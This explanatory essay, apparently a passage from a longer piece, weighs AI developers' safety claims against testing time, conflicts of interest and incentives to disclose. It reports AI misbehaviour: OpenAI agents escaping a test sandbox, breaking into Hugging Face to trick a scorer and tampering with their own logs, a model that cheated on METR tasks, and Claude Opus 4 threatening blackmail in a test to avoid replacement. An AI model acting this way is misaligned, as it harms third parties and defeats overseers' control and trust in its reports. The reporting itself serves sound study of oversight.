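Testers also have to finish some tasks before they can start others. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Suppose a team of four needs three days to set up. It then has 8 tester-days to search for the hazard in a five-day period and 28 in a ten-day period, so doubling the period cuts the chance of missing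 the hazard from 67% to 25%.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most tests of this kind. But Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may change the model so much in that time that the version tested no longer resembles the one released.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which summarises the report, eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had "just days" for testing. Some had spent six months testing GPT-4 and had found worrying abilities only after two months. If such an ability typically takes two months, or about 40 working days, to find, the same team would miss it 88% of the time in five days.

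City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the new pace "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also reports complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The company had reportedly run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve further training on specialised data, only on older and weaker models, and had tested intermediate versions instead of the final ones. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

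The people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 were anonymous, and testers naturally want more time. GPT-4 may also be an unusually generous comparison, since its testers were still working out how to test such a model. But the six-month figure predates those anonymous accounts, since the Financial Times (2023) had already reported that outside testers worked on GPT-4 over a six-month period.

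The contrast was smaller for some testers than the report suggests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. According to the list, METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released days after the report, took 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, so very short periods were not new.

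Later periods have varied just as much.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 15 working days |

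None of these meets the EU code's 20 working days. Apollo Research had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the UK institute, which had tested Astra before its release, got no early access to Mythos 5.1. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

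Longer access does not always mean more careful testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. Yet xAI later received a failing grade in the institute's 2026 index. It did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people tested the model or what they looked for.

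Testers may also understate the problem in public. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because developers give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed both the short testing periods and the limited access to this dependence.

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates to follow a test from beginning to end.

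| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

To prevent biological misuse, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate filters to block them. SecureBio tested the refusals alone, with the filters disabled, by asking for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused these requests every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent a version that refused them all.

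Ordinary users would not have encountered the fault directly, because every version with the full production safeguards always refused the task. The missing layer of protection still mattered, because attackers sometimes get past filters and developers switch them off for some trusted customers.

SecureBio found the fault within five days, but this seems to be only weak support for OpenAI's view that short tests can be thorough, because the fault was easy to find. It appeared in about 98% of attempts on a test that SecureBio had already built, so an afternoon might have been enough. The full three weeks of testing could still have missed a fault that appeared in one request in a thousand, or one that needed a new kind of test.

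Developers also need time to fix the problems that testers find and to have the fixes checked. OpenAI took a week to supply a repaired version, and SecureBio had another week to examine it. If the release had been scheduled for 2 November, OpenAI would have known about the fault and had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model with only the filters to stop such requests.

A repair is also open to doubt because a developer could train a model to pass the particular test it failed. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some of its tasks entirely private, withholding answers, and forbidding developers to train on its tests. Its report of a complete repair is therefore better evidence than a developer's own statement that the problem is fixed, though one week is a short time to look for side effects.

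### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug regulation is a rare case where decisions made under a deadline can be compared with decisions made at other times. A 1992 US law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, but required it to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or lose funding. A 1997 law shortened the deadline to ten months. Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* reports that approvals then bunched in the two months before the deadline.

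In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA had approved just before its review deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). The interval is wide because few drugs are withdrawn. If 3% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, but the interval would range from 4% to 46%.

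FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the journal that published the study. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected errors in their data and said the pattern remained. In 2012 Carpenter published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* with Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall. It again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. The second study adds some support, but less than an independent study would, because Carpenter led both and they cover many of the same drugs.

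*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in how often they carried a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. This earlier finding is more reassuring, but it answers a different question. At least two of the researchers worked for the FDA, which had an interest in the result, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there was none.

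Both findings could be true. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could review a drug in fewer months without putting less staff time into it. Average safety might then stay the same even if staff rushed some decisions that were still open as the deadline approached. Those drugs may also have been harder to judge, in which case the deadline did not cause all of their later problems.

The parallel with AI is loose, because FDA reviewers have nothing to sell and usually have months to work. An AI developer sets its own release date and can postpone it, which should make rushed decisions easier to avoid, but it loses money by postponing. The drug studies give readers some reason to be more cautious when a developer concludes just before a launch that its model is safe, but the findings are too uncertain to determine how much more cautious to be.

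### When the schedule leads people to cheat

A deadline can also make people less honest about the tests they run. In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Japanese car maker owned by Toyota, admitted that it had rigged side-collision tests for about 88,000 cars after an insider reported it. In December an independent committee that the company had appointed reported 174 irregularities affecting 64 models, some of them sold under other brands. In some tests, staff had used a timer to set off an airbag that the car's own sensors should have triggered. Daihatsu stopped shipments of all its models.

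The committee put much of the blame on extremely tight development schedules. Staff felt they had to pass each crash test on the first attempt, since a failure would have meant changing the design and missing the launch date. The committee held managers more responsible than engineers, because the managers had imposed the schedules and did not notice what was happening.

Staff caught falsifying tests have an obvious reason to blame the schedule, and many car makers work to tight deadlines without cheating. Japan's transport ministry checked the models and let most of them back on sale, so many of the cars would probably have passed honest tests. A reader who trusted Daihatsu's safety claims would usually have been right that the car was safe, even though it had not been properly tested.

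In the model of testing time, pressure of this kind lowers *h* as well as *d*. If a tight schedule reduced *h* from 0.9 to 0.7, a reader who saw a clean result after sixty tester-days would put the probability of the hazard at 3.6% instead of 1.6%. AI developers can repeat most tests far more cheaply than Daihatsu could crash another car, so an honest second attempt is easier for them. But a dangerous result can still delay a launch, which gives developers a reason to repeat a test until they get a convenient answer.

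### Three defences of short tests

OpenAI argues that automated tests do more in a day, which could in principle fully answer the complaint about short testing periods, but automation speeds up some searches much more than others. If it makes each tester ten times as productive, five tester-days do the work of fifty and miss the hazard only 8% of the time. If it does so for only half of the possible hazards, five tester-days miss the hazard 43% of the time.

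Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks that had worked in earlier testing periods and attacked the model with new automated methods. Rerunning old attacks is a good way to check that known problems have not returned, but new tests take time and money to create. The head of one testing company told Axios that a harder hacking benchmark would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

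People also have to check the results of automated tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 in which METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks about 13 hours long. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the runs and found that some successes were cheating. Automated tests can also stop too early, just as human testers can. OpenAI cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The institute has warned that low-budget tests may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

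Developers can also point out that they have already tested earlier versions of the same model. Suppose testers spent sixty tester-days on the previous version and five on the new one. If each old day counts as half a new one, the total is equivalent to 35 new days, and a clean result lowers the reader's estimated probability of the hazard from 10% to 1.9%. Five days alone would lower it only to 8%.

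When judging a new model, readers should give tests of an earlier model's safeguards much less weight than tests of its abilities, because developers can change a model's behaviour quickly and late in development. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's main virology test, so the older result was a good guide to the newer model's knowledge. But the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, while its predecessors had refused all of them, so the earlier results did not predict its refusals.

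The third defence is staged release, in which a developer first offers a model to a few customers and learns from what happens. If 100 organisations each notice as much in a month as a tester would in a day, they add 100 tester-days and would miss the hazard less than 1% of the time. But customers doing ordinary work rarely look for ways to misuse a model, so they could add far fewer than 100 tester-days.

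OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that its testers measured the model's biological safeguards only after that release. They found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This evidence is useful, but it came too late for a launch-day system card. It protects the wider public only if the developer acts on it before releasing the model more widely, and readers should count such evidence only once it arrives.

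Staged release also assumes that the danger begins with release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has argued that a capable misaligned model would do harm during training or internal testing, and some evaluators want outside tests to start then. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't guarantee how much testing is done in that time.

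### What to look for in a system card

If a system card omits the testers' hours, and a reader thinks five tester-days and sixty are equally likely, a clean result lowers her belief in the hazard from 10% to 4.4%. Her estimate should then rise to 8% if she learns that it was five, or fall to 0.6% if it was sixty. Developers with long tests gain by publishing the hours, which reveal almost nothing to an attacker, so leaving them out suggests that the test was short. OpenAI would have especially little excuse for omitting them, since it recommends in its own playbook that test reports state the time and computing budget, the exact system tested and its safeguards.

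The version tested matters because the developer may have changed the relevant part of the model after the test. Of the three weeks spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra, only the final week, on the repaired version, counts in full as evidence about its refusals. Results on its biological knowledge from the first two weeks still apply, because the versions differed only in their safeguards.

Readers should also look for questions that the testers left open. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a robust measurement because the model cheated. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Readers should therefore apply part of the discount they apply to OpenAI's own claims, though the conclusion may well be right. An unfinished or failed test should count as zero tester-days for the hazard it was meant to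 find, even if the system card lists it among the tests that found no cause for concern.

The dates of the final test report and the release show whether a bad result could have changed anything. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on a Friday, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The October fault had taken a week to repair, so if the final report had revealed a similar one, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or go ahead without a fix.

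## Dismissing sound claims and believing false ones

Readers can discount developers' claims too much. The strongest form of this criticism is that readers reject a claim because of who made it, without looking at the evidence, even though developers know the most about the model. A developer has the model's weights, training records and usage logs, and can run tests that outsiders cannot.

A developer's expertise can outweigh its conflict of interest. Suppose a developer has a test that 99% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones pass, and *h*, the chance of a faithful report, is 0.9. An outsider with no stake but poor access has a test that 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass. The developer's all-clear has a likelihood ratio of about 9, against 4 for the outsider's. A reader who starts with a 0.70 probability that the model is safe should therefore move to 0.955 after the developer's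 all-clear, but only to 0.90 after the outsider's. As long as *h* is above about 0.76, a reader who ignores the developer on principle is ignoring the better evidence.

### When pointing to an interest is a fair reply

Logic textbooks call an attack on the speaker instead of the argument an *ad hominem*, and usually call it *circumstantial* if it concerns the speaker's interests. The philosopher Douglas Walton preferred to reserve "circumstantial" for cases where people's conduct contradicts their advice, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. He classed attacks on a speaker's interests separately, as allegations of bias, and thought that either kind of attack could be reasonable or fallacious.

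Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, give the example of Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and that dealing with it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton consider this a good reply, especially if Wilma had not mentioned her board seat. It raises a doubt that she could answer by citing an independent investigation. Bob would commit a fallacy if he treated her board seat as proof that nothing she said could be worth hearing.

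Walton's *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010) lists questions for judging ad hominem attacks. One is whether the argument under attack depends on the speaker's credibility. Another is whether the critic concludes only that the speaker's credibility is in doubt, or that the claim is false. OpenAI did not describe the tests behind its claim that its safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, so the claim depends on OpenAI's credibility. Pointing to OpenAI's interest is therefore a fair reply, but it does not show that the safeguards would have failed.

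Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that people who point out a bias seldom claim that it proves anyone wrong, and usually just want listeners to be on their guard. Even Newport, who wants to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely, does not call them false.

Many safety claims rest partly on the company's word and partly on reasoning that anyone can check. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Lawrence Chan describes how OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, and access to GPT-4 improved students' performance at three and experts' at all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, so it applied a stricter threshold for statistical significance and reported no significant effect. Chan objects that the stages are parts of a single task and that the combined improvement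 was statistically significant.

Chan chose this analysis after the results were known, so it may not be the right one. But the dispute is about statistics, and OpenAI's motives cannot settle it. A reader who ignored the report because OpenAI wrote it would have missed the figures that count against OpenAI's conclusion.

Chan found more broadly that AI companies' headlines often mislead, but that their specific claims about test scores "are almost always correct". For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on a test of general knowledge, but it had used a helpful prompting method that it did not use for the rival models in the comparison. With the same method as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Both scores were accurate, so readers should have doubted only the comparison. However, Chan was writing about what models can do, and companies may be less careful with claims about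 safety.

Krabbe and Walton also describe a trap in which a speaker can be attacked whichever side she takes. If Wilma had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have accused her of hypocrisy for helping to run a coal company. AI developers face a similar trap when critics dismiss their assurances of safety as sales talk and their warnings as hype. Krabbe and Walton's solution is that the speaker has a burden, but one that must be possible to meet. Critics who ask a developer what test score would change its mind should therefore be able to say what evidence from the developer would change theirs.

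### Doctors who marked down company-funded trials

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues tested how much doctors discount company-funded research. They invited 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 took part. Each doctor read summaries of three fictional trials of fictional drugs for cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about funding. Some summaries named no funder, others the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and others a large drug company with financial ties to the lead author. All the trials reported similar, statistically significant benefits.

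The doctors recognised good design and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in more rigorous trials. But they discounted company-funded trials, even the most rigorous ones. Science-Based Medicine, a blog by doctors, quotes the main results.

| Effect of naming a company as funder, compared with naming nobody | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the trial as highly rigorous | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.87 |
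| Having confidence in the results | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| Being willing to prescribe the drug | 0.68 | 0.49 to 0.94 |

An odds ratio of 0.68 means that if half the doctors would prescribe a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would prescribe it when the summary named a company as the funder. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

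The doctors' lower confidence is easier to defend by Walton's standard than their lower rating for rigour. They could judge the trial's design for themselves from the summaries, but they could not see whether the company had withheld data or left other trials unpublished. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues for some discount on these grounds, but adds that nobody knows precisely how large it should be.

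Kesselheim and colleagues warned that excessive scepticism could keep good results from reaching patients. According to BioCentury, Jeffrey Drazen, who edited NEJM, which published the study, argued that researchers with NIH money also have incentives, such as promotion, and that doctors should judge a trial by its full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, sided with the sceptical doctors.

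Later studies mostly did not find the same distrust. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its credibility at 4.64 when the summary named a company as the funder and 4.76 when it named no funder, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results, so they seem to have known about the bias without allowing for it. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no significant effect on confidence.

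An experiment on real decisions had a similar result. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) followed 838 reviewers who assessed 1,480 papers for a medical journal. Some reviewers were shown the authors' conflicts of interest and others were not. John and colleagues concluded that seeing the conflicts had no effect on any rating of quality.

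One possible explanation is that Kesselheim's doctors knew what the researchers were looking for, while the Dutch psychiatrists did not. According to the NEJM post, Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding, although their invitation had mentioned only prescribing decisions. Doctors who know that someone is studying their scepticism may show more of it than they would at work.

### Advisers who exaggerated more after a warning

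The opposite error is to believe someone too readily when they have a stake in the claim. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest, and that disclosing the conflict can make the advice worse.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They suggested a value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates, but some advisers earned more when the estimators' estimates were high.

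| What earned the adviser more | Did the estimator know? | Average advice (average true value $18.16) |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high estimate | No | $20.16 |
| A high estimate | Yes | $24.16 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 above their private estimates when the estimators did not know about the conflict, and more than $7 above when the estimators knew. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so estimators had to subtract $4 more to avoid ending up worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more because they felt freer to do so after giving a warning, and because they wanted to make up for the discount they expected. In Kartik's model, where lying has a downside for the speaker, the listener correctly discounts the exaggeration, but people in experiments often don't.

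Knowing that someone is trying to manipulate them may not protect people either. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that whoever supplied the figure wanted them to answer too high or too low. The figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

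Other researchers dispute the claim that disclosure makes advice worse. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had reputations to protect or listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious, because advisers knew the true value within a narrow range and often gave advice outside it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, report that mandatory disclosure can still do harm when advisers care about their reputations.

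Cain is defending his own results, but the distinction he and Banker draw is useful for AI. A false score on a test that outsiders can rerun is like advice outside the range, while a rating of "very low" risk is like advice within it.

The evidence that listeners adjust too little is broader than the evidence that disclosure corrupts advisers, since the Dutch psychiatrists and the journal's reviewers hardly adjusted at all. But some advisers with a conflict give good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, point out that earlier research often confused the effects of disclosure with those of poor advice. They studied advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict, and describe a "disclosure penalty" for them. A reader can therefore believe a false claim or dismiss a sound one, and she can't tell which mistake she is making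 from how strongly she feels suspicion or trust.

### Keeping the stakes out of the belief

Once a reader has decided how far to believe a claim, she still has to decide what to do. Suppose that relying on a safe model gains her 1 unit, relying on an unsafe one costs her 20, and not relying on the model gains and costs nothing. If the model is safe with probability *p*, then:

average gain from relying on it = *p* − 20(1 − *p*)

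This is positive only if *p* is above 20/21, or about 0.952. In general, if the loss from an unsafe model is *C* times the gain from a safe one, she should rely on it only if *p* is above *C*/(*C* + 1).

In the running example, the disinterested tester's word raises the reader's belief from 0.70 to 0.957, which is just enough to justify relying on the model. Doing so gains her 0.09 units on average. The company's word raises her belief only to 0.787, and relying on the model would then lose her about 3.5 units on average. Even with a test as accurate as the tester's, a company would need an *h* of about 0.99 for its word to be enough.

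The verdict changes with the stakes. The last column of the table assumes that the company and the tester make their errors independently.

| Cost of an unsafe model, in units | Belief needed | Company's word (0.787) | Tester's word (0.957) | Both (0.972) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | Rely | Rely | Rely |
| 3 | 0.750 | Rely | Rely | Rely |
| 20 | 0.952 | Don't rely | Rely | Rely |
| 30 | 0.968 | Don't rely | Don't rely | Rely |

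When the stakes are even, the reader's starting belief of 0.70 is already enough without the company's word. When an unsafe model would cause a loss of 3 units, the starting belief is enough only with the company's word added. At 30 units, the reader needs both the company's word and the other source, so ignoring the company entirely would lead to the wrong decision.

The discount should therefore affect how likely someone thinks a safety claim is to be true, while the stakes should affect how sure she needs to be before acting on it. Someone who disbelieves the company because a mistake would be terrible, and also demands near-certainty before acting, has counted the same danger twice. If she divides her odds by 20 because of the danger and still requires odds of 20 to 1, she will rely on a model only if the evidence supports odds of 400 to 1, or 99.75%, that it is safe. She would turn down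 a model that was 99% likely to be safe, even though relying on it would gain her 0.79 units on average.

Lowering *h* because the company gains from being believed, however, is not double counting. That gain affects how likely the company is to give a false all-clear, while the reader's possible loss usually does not.

Separating belief from decision also shows what could change a sceptic's mind. A sceptic who doubts the company's honesty needs better evidence that the model is safe, while one who believes the company but fears the consequences of a mistake may need only a way to limit the damage. If a hospital has doctors check everything the model writes, and this cuts the harm an unsafe model would do from 20 units to 3 without reducing the benefit of a safe one, the company's word becomes enough to justify using the model.

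## Whether general distrust discourages disclosure

How readers treat one safety report can affect what developers disclose in the next. If readers disbelieve a candid report as much as an empty one, and its bad news also leads to hostile headlines and lawsuits, a developer may be better off publishing less.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought other AI companies might become less open to avoid the kind of backlash Anthropic faced over its 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4. The card described a test, set in a fictional company, in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he went ahead with replacing it. The result made alarming headlines, and some people on social media said it would make users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

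Her examples of secrecy don't show that this happened. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a thin report on it weeks later, in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, also in April. Both came before Anthropic's card, which appeared in May. Anthropic did not cut back afterward either, and its card for Mythos Preview the following April was about twice as long.

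If developers published less, other developers would lose information too. Cotra writes that companies find it legally and socially hard to share details with competitors privately, so their researchers read one another's public reports to learn about problems such as monitoring.

The opposite argument is that suspicion makes companies disclose more, because readers assume the worst about whatever a company leaves out. Both arguments can be right, because distrust can mean doubting a company's reassurances, which encourages disclosure, or punishing its admissions, which discourages it.

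### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer can publish a full report, which admits a flaw, or a thin one, which doesn't. Each percentage point that a report adds to readers' belief that the model is safe is worth $10 million to the developer. The full report is the better choice if:

value of a point × (belief after the full report − belief after the thin one) > cost of the admission

Readers start at 0.70, and the admission normally costs $50 million in bad publicity and legal fees.

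| Response | Belief after full report | Belief after thin report | Net gain from full report | Net gain from thin report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers give both reports the same credit | 0.75 | 0.75 | $0 | $50 million |
| Readers distrust the thin report | 0.75 | 0.65 | $0 | −$50 million |
| Readers distrust the thin report, but the admission costs $150 million | 0.75 | 0.65 | −$100 million | −$50 million |
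| Readers give both the same credit, and the admission costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | $50 million | $50 million |

When readers give both reports the same credit, the developer publishes the thin one, as Goldman feared. If readers distrust the thin report, the full one becomes the developer's better choice, even though readers believe it no more than before. But if they punish the admission heavily enough, the thin report becomes the better choice again. If they stop punishing the admission but still give both reports the same credit, the developer has no reason to prefer either.

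Some of the losses a developer suffers after admitting a flaw come from customers responding sensibly to the news. Customers who learn that a model attacks other companies' computers, for example, should be warier of it. The losses that discourage disclosure are those that a company with the same flaw would avoid by hiding it.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The US government deliberately reduced that penalty in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System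 instead, and it removes names before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out about it some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. It gives pilots a reason to report because those who say nothing may still be caught and penalized.

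The system has received more than two million reports, but air traffic grew and filing became easier, so the total doesn't show how much the immunity contributed. An earlier scheme is better evidence. In 1968 the FAA promised not to punish pilots who reported near mid-air collisions, and reports rose sharply. Reports fell after the FAA withdrew the promise in the early 1970s.

Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots stayed silent. The scheme would be harder to copy in AI, because so few companies build the most capable models that readers could often guess which developer had filed an anonymous report. Anonymous reporting might work better for individual employees, who, like pilots, have careers to protect.

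### Hospitals that admit errors

In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating harm to patients, telling them what it found and offering compensation where its care was at fault. It continued to defend care it considered sound. In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
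| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs fell by about 59%, but the study covered one health system with no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. A later study that compared four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals found that new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse.

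These results suggest that admitting errors can cost an institution less than its lawyers fear. The studies measured claims and costs, so they don't show whether doctors admitted more errors. Patients also often know already that something went wrong, while an AI developer may be the only one who knows about a failure in its own tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Such a failure affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off and no direct internet access. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

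Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as Willison notes. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) took responsibility. It said the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test, and its own security team had discovered the unusual activity.

Later reports made both statements look incomplete. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares OpenAI's 37-page account from August with a 91-page analysis by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's internal alert had come on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. According to METR and Redwood, the agents could produce the answers before the attack and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. They also report that the agents tampered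 with the logs of their own actions.

The outside investigators also found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report gave no number, though the company accepted METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Those would help outsiders judge how far it had pushed the agents towards this behaviour.

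OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the team spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and focused mostly on one week in July. The report's findings are much better evidence about that week than about the months before it, when the agents began using the message board.

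### Demands for more detail

Much of the criticism of OpenAI was that it had disclosed too little. Helen Toner asked it to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the attack (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). The headline of Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) compared OpenAI's disclosure unfavourably with Hugging Face's. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its report and from the outside investigators (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that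 it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*).

Under this kind of pressure, a developer loses more by publishing a thin report, so the pressure should encourage disclosure. But it can be unfair to early announcements. OpenAI's seven bullet points were an update to preliminary findings, published while the investigation was still under way. When its agents breached an Australian government health statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month before telling the government, and later apologised for holding back until its investigation was complete. If critics judge a first notice by its speed and a final report by its detail, a developer has less reason to delay.

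Other responses concerned the danger itself. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack and called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. Such proposals may be justified, but they can seriously harm a company that admits an incident. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, a business academic, who warned that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

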